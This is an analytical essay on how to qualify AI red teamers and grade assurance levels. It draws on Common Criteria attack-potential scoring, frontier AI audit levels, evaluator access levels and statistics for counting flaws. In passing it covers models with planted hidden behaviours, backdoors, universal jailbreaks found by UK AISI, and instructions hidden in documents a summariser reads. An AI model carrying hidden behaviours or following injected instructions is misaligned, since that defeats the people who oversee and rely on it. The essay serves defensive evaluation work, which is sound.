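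Sheshadri and colleagues separate the tester's effect from that of the conditions more cleanly, because one AI agent did all the testing. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat window and 58.0% with the best tool. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings helped on some models, but on the models trained most strongly against disclosure, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

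Tools also changed which behaviours the agent found. When it could read summaries from another automated tester, it identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. It spotted a bias about animal welfare in 37 runs instead of 60, apparently because it relied on the summaries instead of exploring. If people react in the same way, a tester who adopts a new tool may need reassessment too. Assessors should therefore fix and record tool access in every round. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the factors that can change a red team's results.

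Anthropic and Sheshadri and colleagues both warn that artificial behaviours, such as planted flaws, may differ from those that arise by themselves. More experiments won't remove this drawback. A tester who does well on planted flaws may have learned to recognise how the organiser plants them. Organisers can reduce this problem by having several people plant flaws in different ways and by including some real flaws that testers found in earlier products.

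### Comparing scores when the targets change

The agent in *AuditBench* succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged across its tools. A tester with the same success rates who was assessed on the easiest group one year and the hardest the next would seem to have lost more than half their ability, even if their skill had not changed.

Group-based z-scores don't solve this. ISO/IEC point out that the participants change from round to round and that results tend to converge as people get used to the scheme. If the standard deviation falls from 3 to 2 while the average stays at 20, a tester who finds 15 flaws in both rounds goes from −1.7 to −2.5 and receives a warning.

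Examiners can compare scores across years by keeping some tasks unchanged, including the target system, and reusing them in later exams. With these tasks as anchors, the Rasch model can place new tasks on the old scale. Suppose five anchors had an average difficulty of 0.4 in 2026, and the examiner reuses them in 2027 with eleven new tasks. The software sets zero at the average skill of each year's test-takers, and it now puts the anchors at −0.1. Since the anchors haven't changed, the 2027 group must be better by 0.5. The examiner adds 0.5 to every 2027 estimate, so a new task at 1.0 moves to 1.5. A returning tester who scored 1.2 in 2026 and 0.3 in 2027 is at 0.8 on the 2026 scale.

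That looks like a loss of 0.4, but the examiner can't be sure of it. A skill estimate from 16 tasks has a standard error of at least 0.5, so the difference between two exams has a standard error of at least 0.7. The adjustment adds a little more error, about 0.23 if 30 people sit each exam. With 16 tasks, an examiner can be confident only of a drop of roughly 1.4 or more, which would take someone from solving half the tasks to solving one in five. Detecting a loss of 0.4 would take about 200 tasks in each exam. A short yearly exam can therefore detect a large drop but will miss a gradual decline, unless the certifier plots each tester's results over several years, as ISO/IEC suggest for laboratories.

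Anchors also become less reliable as their solutions leak. If four anchors appear easier by about 0.5 and the fifth by 2, the examiner should drop the fifth. If all five have leaked, they all appear easier together, and the examiner can't distinguish the leak from a stronger group. Replacing a few anchors each year is safer, because no task stays in use for long and consecutive exams always share some anchors.

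A frozen AI agent offers another check, because it will not have read solutions that leaked later. The examiner can run the same version on the old and new tasks and compare its success rates. One run per task would be of little use, because results vary between runs. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), AI models attacked one unchanging target 400 times. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, fully succeeded in 56% of its 100 runs and took a different path in 98 of them. Even with 100 runs, the success rate has a standard error of 5 points. The agent can only supplement the human anchors, because Anthropic notes that agents fail in ways that people don't, and a task that gets harder for an agent may be no harder for a person.

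### Does periodic reassessment improve people's work?

Medicine has debated reassessment the longest. In 1990, the American Board of Internal Medicine began issuing certificates that expire, but doctors who had certified earlier kept theirs for life, so researchers could compare doctors who had to recertify with doctors who didn't. JAMA published two such comparisons in 2014. In the first, according to *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, a 2025 commentary, the requirement did not reduce hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented. In the second, at Veterans Affairs medical centres, researchers could not discern a difference in care between the two groups.

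The commentary cites an analysis of the wider literature in which 16 of 33 studies linked recertification with better outcomes, 14 found no link and three linked it with worse outcomes. The studies were too weak to support firm conclusions. Before the JAMA papers, Buscemi and colleagues had also found no strong evidence that certified or recertified internists have healthier patients.

These results don't show that reassessment is useless. Preventable admissions also depend on patients' incomes and on whether they can get an appointment, so they are an imprecise measure of a doctor's skill. The doctors with lifetime certificates had all passed an exam once and could keep learning without another. Red teaming may also gain more from reassessment than medicine does, because a tester's favourite attack may stop working with the next model release, while knowledge of anatomy stays useful for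 a doctor's whole career. But a benefit was hard to find in medicine even with decades of records and large numbers of doctors, so a red-teaming certifier should not promise one.

Certifiers could test whether the renewal interval affects skill by randomly assigning new holders to renew after one year or after three, then giving everyone the same blind planted-flaw test at the end of the third year. If the number of flaws testers find has a standard deviation of 3, about 64 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 1.5 flaws between the group averages. Few domains have 128 certified testers today, but a scheme for text models might reach that number.

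Doctors' objections to recertification would also apply to red teamers. *Maintenance of Certification*, a critique from 2013, argues that doctors should certify once, early and for life, then study whatever their own patients require instead of following a "one size fits all" programme. Buscemi and colleagues report concerns about cost and relevance, and low participation among doctors who could choose whether to take part. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* adds the complaint that an hour of education earns one credit whether or not it improves the doctor's practice. The same complaint could apply to Learn Prompting's modules and OffSec's education credits.

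Reassessment costs add up for a tester with several endorsements. OffSec charges $799 for its OSCP+ recertification exam and also collects an annual maintenance fee from people who renew by passing another exam. If marking a 16-task exam costs $480 and the exam takes a day, yearly exams for four endorsements would cost $1,920 to mark and take four days of unpaid time. Large security firms can absorb that, but a freelancer who tests image models for two clients a year may let the credential lapse. The scheme would then lose the kind of outsider it needs.

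Renewing all four every three years would cut the yearly average to $640 and just over a day, but would leave a long gap in a field where attacks go out of date quickly. A compromise would be a full exam every three years and, in between, a half-day check on a current target with planted flaws. The check would cover only the endorsements the tester had used in paid work that year. The certificate would show the others as "not recently tested", and the tester could take the check for any of them if a client asked.

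## Assurance levels already in use or proposed

A tester with a current credential can still do little in one afternoon with only chat access, so an assurance level has to describe the test itself. It can grade the strength of the attack attempted and the testers' skill, access, time spent, and independence from the company that built the target.

Adding these grades into one number hides the weak ones. Suppose a scheme awards one to four points for each. Team A consists of independent experts who attack hard for three days through a chat window, and earns 4 for attack strength, 4 for skill, 1 for access, 1 for time and 4 for independence. Team B consists of the developer's own junior contractors, who spend three months with full access, and earns 3, 1, 4, 4 and 2 in the same order. Both tests score 14. Team A could not look inside the model and Team B might not recognise a flaw, but a buyer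 who sees only the total would not learn either weakness. If the lowest grade set the level, both tests would get a 1. Publishing all five grades would be more useful still, because buyers could see where each test was weak.

### The Common Criteria

Governments have long used the Common Criteria to judge the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels, and iTeh's *EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026), a seller's summary of the new European edition, lists the same seven. At each higher level, the evaluators receive more evidence, do more work, or both.

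| Level | Official name | Main addition | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests of the product as sold and a search for published weaknesses | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Design information and the developer's test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller tests and checks on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Source code or its equivalent | Enhanced-Basic |
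| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A formal high-level design, with every developer test confirmed | High |

These levels are packages of minimum requirements, so a developer cannot use strength in one area to make up for a gap in another. A developer may exceed a package's requirements, for example by adding the vulnerability analysis from EAL6 to EAL4, but may not claim EAL4 without meeting all its requirements.

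The assumed attacker gets no stronger between EAL1 and EAL3, or between EAL6 and EAL7, because those steps mostly add evidence about how the developer designed, tested and protected the product. A buyer who cares mainly about attacks should therefore ask which vulnerability analysis the evaluators carried out.

The upper Common Criteria levels would fit AI models badly. From EAL5 up, the developer has to describe the design semi-formally, and nobody can yet describe what billions of trained weights do in that way. Common Criteria limits EAL7 in practice to products with "tightly focused security functionality", which a general-purpose chatbot lacks. The filters and other software around a model might qualify, but for the model itself the useful part of the standard is its method of rating attackers.

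### Calculating attack potential

Common Criteria's manual for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022), rates an attack by what an attacker needs to carry it out. Evaluators score five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
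| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 means that an attacker with Basic potential could succeed. The higher bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). The product fails if an attack works and its rating is no higher than the attack potential the level assumes. If the attack needs a stronger attacker, the product can pass, and evaluators report the flaw as a "residual vulnerability".

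The manual works through an example with a login number of at least four digits. The system forbids repeated digits and runs such as 7654, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible four-digit numbers, less 14 runs, or 5,026. A locking feature holds an attacker to 60 guesses an hour. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours. That is less than a week, so the attack earns 1 point for time. A layman can do it with standard equipment and public information, and the manual puts the total at 1. (It describes access as "easy", which should add a second point, but the attack is far below the Enhanced-Basic band either way.)

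Adding points makes sense here because attackers can trade one resource for another. In the table, a proficient person who works for two months (3 + 7) scores the same as an expert who works for one (6 + 4). Adding points would be a poor way to grade testers, because a client can't be sure that a proficient tester will find in two months what an expert would find in one.

The expertise row connects a tester's qualification to a level. Evaluators have to act as an attacker as strong as the one the level assumes, so a laboratory that wants to test at EAL6 needs people who can carry out attacks worth 20 to 24 points. The manual defines a proficient person as someone familiar with the security behaviour of that type of product. An expert also knows the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. Several proficient people still count as proficient. "Multiple experts" applies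 only when separate steps of an attack need expertise in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

Similarly, an attack that gets a model to give accurate laboratory advice may need one expert in biology and another in language models. A red-teaming scheme could use these definitions to set a staffing rule that any test assuming a High attacker must include someone with an expert-grade endorsement in each field the likely attacks require. The manual sets no such rule and leaves each national scheme to verify its evaluators' competence.

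### Applying the calculation to AI models

Suppose testers get an image-to-video generator to show a real person committing a crime, which its rules forbid. The attack required three weeks of development (4 points), an expert in such models (6), public information (0), access throughout the three weeks (4) and an ordinary computer (0). The total is 14, or Moderate, so the generator could still pass at EAL4 but not at EAL5. Another evaluator might argue that anyone can open new accounts without risk, which makes access unlimited. That one judgment would lower the total to 10, and the generator would fail EAL4 as well.

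An attack on a generative model may work only occasionally, which makes the time factor harder to rate. The login example shows how to deal with this. If an attack works once in 200 tries and the attacker can try once a minute, it takes about three hours on average and scores no points for time. If the developer limits each account to one try a day, an attacker with one account needs about 200 days, which scores 19 points. With 400 accounts, the attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding within a day. The manual rates access as difficult (10 points) if an attack uses up 100 or more samples of a product, and an AI scheme could treat accounts the same way. The attacker would choose the route with the lower score, so the rating should be 10, not 19.

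The table also handles automated attacks poorly. It counts calendar time, so an attack that runs a thousand AI agents for a day scores no points for time. The manual classes hundreds of linked PCs as specialised equipment, which would add only 4 points. A specially trained attacking model, such as the one OpenAI built and kept for its own use, would probably count as bespoke equipment and add 7. A table for AI models should probably include bands for the number of attempts and the cost of computing.

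Knowledge of the target is easier to transfer. An attacker needs only public information about a model with downloadable weights, while the design of a hosted product's filters may be restricted or sensitive. Testers often get more help than a real attacker would, such as a copy of the model without safety training. Hardware evaluators get similar help from "open samples", whose secrets they know, and the rating guide from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has rules for these samples. In both cases the rating has to reflect what an outsider would need, or the help would make the product look weaker than it is.

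An attack also becomes easier once somebody publishes it. JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, guidance for smartcard evaluators, therefore separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it, for example after a script appears on the internet. When an attack is "mature", its rating no longer includes points for the time or expertise that went into developing it. The video attack might score 14 for the person who discovered it and 1 for a layman who copies it the same day. An AI scheme should record both scores, since a single post can let laymen repeat an attack that was hard to find.

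Attack potential also covers only attacks that break a requirement the developer has listed. It cannot be calculated for a harm that nobody thought to list, although finding such harms is a large part of a red team's value. Common Criteria does say that the manual's figures are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them for a particular technology.

### AI Assurance Levels for whole companies

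*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to grade audits of companies that build the most capable models. A red-team test of a single model would supply only part of the evidence for such an audit.

The audit covers the whole company because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the risk. A developer may have a well-guarded public chatbot and a riskier internal version with more permissions. It may change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and securing a product does little good if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly protected server. Auditors therefore also examine computing hardware and how the company makes decisions.

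| Level | Length | Access | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, with filters on or off, and some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
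| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and do limited red teaming, but mostly trust the company's statements. They can catch obvious failures but would probably miss a capability that takes skill to draw out. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier developers because it matches the best current practice. They count the research group METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples.

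AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. Auditors at this level rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, red-team beyond the standard probes, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness or a company's habit of reporting only its best results. It would probably not expose a secret training run, because the auditors still assume the company isn't deceiving them.

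AAL-3 removes most of that trust and AAL-4 nearly all of it, so neither is feasible yet. To rule out undisclosed training, auditors would need to account for how the company uses its computers, which is technically hard. They would also need to study a model's internals without being able to leak them. One tool for this has been tried with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that no customer used. AAL-3 also calls for several accredited auditors paid by someone other than the company. AAL-4 calls for checks on the hardware itself, independent teams that share no tools, and probably government involvement. It aims for a standard of proof that rival countries could use to verify a treaty. The 2027 dates assume that significant investment starts soon.

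Under the paper's proposal, auditors need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. If no single organisation has all of this, a lead auditor hires subcontractors and takes responsibility for the whole audit. The lead auditor may not hold direct shares in the company, and fees may not depend on the findings. Many suitable experts own shares in AI companies, so they could take narrower roles under the proposal if they disclose their holdings.

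None of these requirements measures skill. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming's effectiveness depends on skill, and they recommend an accreditation programme with specialty endorsements, but the levels do not require experts to achieve a set detection rate or pass an examination.

### Access levels for outside evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines one access level for each of these.

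- **AL1 (best practice).** Evaluators send prompts to the model and read its answers and its reasoning. They also get a version trained without refusals, and can switch the filters off. It might suit a minor update.
- **AL2 (state of the art).** Evaluators can also retrain the model on their own data, see the probabilities it assigns to each word, and see how the filters respond. It might suit a model with a significant jump in ability.
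- **AL3 (more innovative).** Evaluators can examine and alter the model's internal workings, inspect the filters directly, and read full internal test reports. As of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried this on a closed model.

More access lets testers find flaws they would otherwise miss. For example, testing a model only through its answers is an unreliable way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, even if the testers know exactly what data went into training. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of access don't seem to substitute for one another, which is a strong reason not to add them into a single score. Charnock and colleagues also let companies combine, say, AL2 access to the model with AL1 information, so an evaluator's report should name a level for each kind of access.

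The time requirements for AL1 and AL2 are confusing. AL1, the lowest level, is described as giving evaluators too little time to design or repeat tests, and AL2 as giving more, yet both specify at least 20 business days, the period the Code suggests for most evaluations. In practice, evaluators have had much less time. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

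Charnock and colleagues admit that they worked from public information and that people can read the Code differently. The European Commission has not adopted their levels as its interpretation, so a company that provides AL1 access can't assume it has complied with the Code.

The three scales also use similar labels for different things. AAL-1 gives auditors the model's raw scores for each possible next word, which the access levels list only at AL3. EAL1 requires no cooperation from the developer.

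| What a level can grade | EAL1–EAL7 (Common Criteria) | AAL-1–AAL-4 (Brundage and colleagues) | AL1–AL3 (Charnock and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of attack | Yes, in four steps | Described in words | No |
| Testers' skill | Indirectly, through the attacker they imitate | Accreditation from AAL-2, but no measure of skill | No |
| Access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time | Only the attacker's | Yes | Only at AL3 |
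| Independence | Same at every level | Stricter at each level | No |

A designer could take the attack ratings from the first column, the independence rules from the second and the access descriptions from the third. The designer would still need a separate measure of the testers' skill, such as the share of planted flaws they find.

### Cost, delay and false confidence

Developers have long complained that Common Criteria evaluations are slow and expensive, and that a new version of a product may be on sale before the old one is certified. According to Common Criteria, EAL4 is probably the highest level that a developer can afford to add to an existing product line. Delay is a bigger problem for AI models, because changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn. Their cheapest assurance level is also expensive for the many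 companies that only build products on other firms' models. Its lower estimate is $300,000, while Forrester gives $200,000 for a red-team assessment of the full stack.

One response is to fix the evaluation time in advance. iTeh's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard, EN 17640, that sets skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work each task needs, so a developer can plan the evaluation. This suits red teaming because clients usually buy testing by the day. But testers may run out of time on a hard target before they have made much progress, so a report of "no serious flaws found" should include the number of days.

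Another reply is to keep the result current. Brundage and colleagues would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, hold a new review after each major release or incident, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically. A certificate would lapse or drop a level when the facts behind it changed. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger this. If the threshold is too low, the company will pay for constant retesting, and if it is too high, customers will rely on a certificate that no longer matches the product.

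The more serious criticism is that people read a high level as proof of safety. The video generator, for example, could pass at EAL4 even though the evaluators had succeeded with the 14-point attack. They would list the flaw as a residual vulnerability, but a customer who saw only "EAL4" on a brochure wouldn't know about it. Even a product at EAL7 may have known flaws that take 25 points to exploit. According to Common Criteria, several flaws that are each hard to exploit can be easier to exploit in combination.

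Defenders of levels can fairly answer that the standard is open about all this and that the customer should read the report, but that is little help to a customer who can't understand it. Brundage and colleagues offer a better answer by listing what an audit cannot detect at each level and giving a model conclusion in plain words. At AAL-1, for instance, an auditor who had spent three weeks testing through the interface might write that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Stating the time, the access and the limited claim together makes the conclusion harder to mistake for a guarantee.

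Older levels such as EAL4 mix the thoroughness of the test with the success of the product, because a product that fails the evaluation doesn't get the certificate. An AI Assurance Level describes only the audit, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. In practice, though, companies may fix problems before the auditors publish, so readers may never learn how bad the first results were.

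### The planned ISO/IEC specification on red teaming

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification on AI red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7. Its published scope, given in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), covers terminology, risks and attack vectors, methods for planning and carrying out a test, reporting procedures, and advice on fitting red teaming into a system's life cycle. The specification applies to every type of AI system, but its scope does not mention assurance levels or how to qualify testers.

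The catalogue entry lists the project at stage 20.00, the registration of new work. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists it under a joint working group of the international committees for AI and for software engineering. A related draft, Part 8 of ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, covers the quality of text generators. It builds on Part 7, the red-teaming part, so any delay to Part 7 could affect it too.

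ISO and IEC describe Part 7 as guidance. A certifier could use guidance to write a syllabus or a test plan, but needs firm requirements to decide that a test falls short of a level. Unless the drafters add them, anyone setting up a scheme with levels for red teaming will have to write the requirements themselves, and could then refer to Part 7 for the vocabulary and the reporting procedure.

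## Tying an assurance level to a test procedure

If a level has no written test procedure, two firms can award it for very different amounts of work. The products, hours and results in the example scheme below are invented. The scheme covers the image-to-video generator and the text summariser, which a hospital uses for patients' notes. As in Common Criteria, each level is a set of minimums.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
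|---|---|---|---|
| Harms, video generator | Harm from a picture and prompt together, misuse of real people's likenesses, harm across frames, forged speech | Also harms specific to the buyer, such as fake news footage | Also a fifth of the extra hours for harms on no list |
| Harms, summariser | Invented or missing facts, unequal treatment of patients, following instructions hidden in a document | Also harms specific to the buyer, such as leaks from other patients' files | Also a fifth of the extra hours for harms on no list |
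| Testers | 2 | 5 | Two separate teams of 5 |
| Credentials | Endorsement for the type of model | Also an endorsement for the subject, held by at least one tester | Also an endorsement for filters and connected software, held in each team |
| Access | A customer's | Also the developer's content rules and list of known flaws | As Level 2 for 5 days, then filters off and a view of the filters' decisions |
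| Hours | 120 in total for video, 190 for the summariser | Level 1, plus 24 per tester | Level 1, plus 20 business days per tester |
| Scoring | Successes in 300 attempts at each harm | Also distinct flaws, graded by severity | Also flaws both teams found, and each tester's time to first success |
| Stopping rule | After the 300th attempt at each harm | After 24 hours, plus 8 more if anyone finds a new serious flaw in the last 8 | After 20 days, with no contact between teams until both report |

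### Level 1: counting attempts

If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if all 300 fail, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. At that confidence level, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, so 30 attempts with no successes give a limit of about 10%, and 3,000 give 0.1%.

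The hours depend on the number of attempts. Testing for four harms with 300 attempts each produces 1,200 video clips. If both testers grade every clip and each needs two minutes per clip, grading takes 80 hours, and preparation and reporting add another 40. With 3,000 attempts per harm, grading alone would take 800 hours. The summariser has only three harms, but checking a summary against its source might take five minutes, so grading 900 summaries twice would take 150 hours. Existing benchmarks may be too small. SafeGen-Bench has about 39 items for each kind of harm, and 39 attempts with no failures would show only that the rate is below about 7%.

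A summariser will probably fail some of the time, so its certificate needs to state a measured failure rate. Six failures in 300 attempts gives a rate of 2%, with an upper limit of about 4%. For the video generator, the certificate might read: "None of 300 attempts at each of the four listed harms succeeded against version 3.2 in March 2027. Attempts of the same kinds probably succeed less than 1% of the time."

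The limit applies only to attempts of the same kinds as those tested, and it assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the testers thought of 10 ideas and reworded each one 30 times. If the rewordings of an idea all succeed or fail together, the batch contains only 10 independent attempts, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. Testers should therefore draw the attempts at random from a large and varied bank.

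Repeating the batch can also invalidate the calculation. If the true rate is 1%, a developer who pays for five batches has a 22% chance of getting at least one clean batch. The certificate should list every batch, including any that failed.

A rate below 1% can still be too high, because a persistent user can try many times. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that tests of widely deployed models consider what unsophisticated users might achieve through persistence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one result by the number of attempts an attacker is allowed. With 50 attempts, for example, the model counts as having resisted only if all 50 fail. An assurance level for a public product could use the same measure.

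The calculation is least reliable against people who change their approach when an attack fails. FAR.AI's searches found no universal attack on GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards across many forbidden requests, in every round of its cybersecurity tests of the system, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The results don't contradict each other, because the institute's testers had much more information about the safeguards than an ordinary user, and the two tests may have covered different subjects. They do show that a clean result from one method is weak evidence that another method would find nothing.

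### Level 2: counting testers

Level 1 testing can't find a flaw that nobody wrote an attempt for, so Level 2 adds five skilled people who search freely. If each independently has a chance p of finding a given flaw, the chance that all five miss it is (1 − p)⁵. When p is 0.4, that is 0.6⁵, or 8%, so the team finds the flaw 92% of the time, compared with only 56% when p is 0.15.

A team of the weaker testers would need 15 people to pass 90%. At 24 hours each, that is 360 hours instead of 120, so a credential that identifies the better testers saves the client 240 hours. The lower detection rate is plausible, since the auditors whom Shenoy and colleagues studied fully identified planted flaws only 17% of the time.

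The value of p has to come from each tester's latest check with planted flaws, done on a similar product in a similar amount of time. A half-day check would probably understate what someone finds in three days. Planting a few flaws in the client's product isn't enough. To show with 95% confidence that a team finds at least 90% of such flaws, the certifier would have to plant 29 and the team would have to find them all (0.9²⁹ is 4.7%). Pooling results from several jobs is more practical.

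Testers also tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of a product's flaws are obvious, and each tester finds 70% of them, while the other half are obscure, and each tester finds 10%. The average is still 40%, but five testers would find almost all the obvious flaws and only 41% of the obscure ones, or about 70% overall instead of 92%. If nobody on the team turns the sound on, p is zero for a forged voice, and adding 50 more testers like them would not help. Choosing people with different endorsements and habits probably helps more than adding a sixth person with the same training.

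For these reasons the certificate shouldn't include the 92%. It could read: "Five certified testers each spent 24 hours attacking version 3.2 with a customer's access. They found four flaws, one of which is still open. In their last assessments they found 40% of planted flaws on average."

The testers work all 24 hours even if someone succeeds in the first hour, because stopping then would leave the other flaws unfound. If they are still finding serious flaws after the extra eight hours, the certificate should record that too.

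### Level 3: counting what two teams share

Using ten testers raises the chance of finding a given harder flaw (p = 0.15) from 56% to 80%. Splitting them into two teams that don't communicate also lets the certifier estimate how many flaws both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

Suppose Team A finds 20 flaws and Team B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. Team B found half of Team A's flaws. If Team B also finds half of all flaws, its 15 are half the total, so the total is 30:

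estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about 5 of the estimated 30 remain. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

The estimate is too low when both teams miss the same kinds of flaws. If the generator has 20 more flaws that testers would notice only by listening to the sound, and neither team listens, the formula still gives 30 when the true total is 50. The estimate is too high when the teams divide the work. If Team A mostly tests pictures while Team B mostly tests sound, they might find only two of the same flaws, and the formula would give 150. Both teams therefore have to cover the whole product, although they would find more flaws for the same money by splitting it.

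The estimate also depends on what counts as the same flaw. If a reviewer misses three of the ten matches between the teams' findings, the teams seem to share only seven flaws, and the estimate rises from 30 to 43. Someone outside both teams should do the matching.

The developer must not repair anything until both teams have finished, because one team can't find a flaw that the developer has already fixed after the other team reported it. Companies usually make repairs during testing. OpenAI changed GPT-5.6's safeguards as findings arrived from four private red-teaming organisations, and reports that it had dealt with all the findings before launch. This made the product safer sooner. If the product isn't yet on sale, a Level 3 test can freeze it for the 20 days and leave repairs and a partial retest until afterwards.

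Testers spend the last fifth of the extra hours looking for harms that are not on any list. No formula estimates how many of these remain, so the certificate can state only how long the testers looked and what they found. A full Level 3 statement might read: "Two teams working separately for 20 days found 25 flaws of the listed kinds, including 10 that both teams found. At least 5 more probably remain. The developer has fixed 22."

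### Expert time to first success

Assessors can also describe a test by how long skilled attackers needed to succeed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 measured this for two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts attacked each system's safeguards against dangerous biology requests. Breaking the earlier system took 10 minutes, and breaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

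The 2026 figures come from other organisations' accounts of the institute's work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity requests. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, cites Anthropic's model card for Claude Fable 5 as reporting that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

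| System | Expert time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, first of the pair | 10 minutes | Biology, using a publicly known attack |
| Unnamed, released six months later | Over 7 hours | Biology, needed a new attack |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6 hours | Cybersecurity, worked on every harmful query OpenAI supplied |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Hours, then days | Single exchanges, then longer agent tasks |
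| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Often within hours | Cybersecurity, with a view of the safety monitor's reasoning |

Hours are easier for a buyer to understand than a success rate, and they give some idea of the effort an attack would take. But the rows aren't comparable. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's results, Davies (2025) calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". He reports that the institute's experts needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break its safeguards on other harms. A single figure for a whole product would hide that difference.

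The time experts take to break a model depends heavily on who they are. UK AISI expects that a novice would have taken far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. The 10-minute result came from people who already knew a public attack that worked, so it mostly measured how quickly they recognised an old weakness. The same team might also break an unchanged model faster a year later, because experts improve. Davies says his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress.

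The reported time also depends on how testers summarize their results. Suppose five testers work separately for up to 40 hours. Four succeed after 2, 5, 9 and 30 hours, and the fifth never does. A developer could say the product held out for 30 hours, and a critic could say two. If all five had stopped at the first success, the team would have spent 10 person-hours. The certificate should list all five times, including "none in 40 hours", alongside the testers' detection rates. If it gives only one time, it should give the median, 9 hours, with the detection rates next to it.

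The organisers must also define success in advance. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) stated that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model, so the one CNAS mentions presumably didn't meet Anthropic's definition.

A certificate should report how long experts took to break the product, but that time shouldn't decide the assurance level. A product that nobody can break for 30 hours is well defended, whereas a high level should mean that the test was thorough. The published times are more useful for choosing how many hours of testing to require. An eight-hour test by experts like UK AISI's would have been just long enough to find the seven-hour attack. Testers three times slower would need 21 hours, which fits within Level 2's 24. The attack that took days to extend to agent tasks is a reason to allow weeks at Level 3.

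### How this compares with current practice

Level 3's 20 business days come from the EU Code of Practice. Real tests range from about a week, for Anthropic's outside evaluators, to more than a month, for the four private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI. These figures are elapsed time, and four people can do four times as much work in a month as one person. A scheme should set both the calendar time and the number of hours the testers work.

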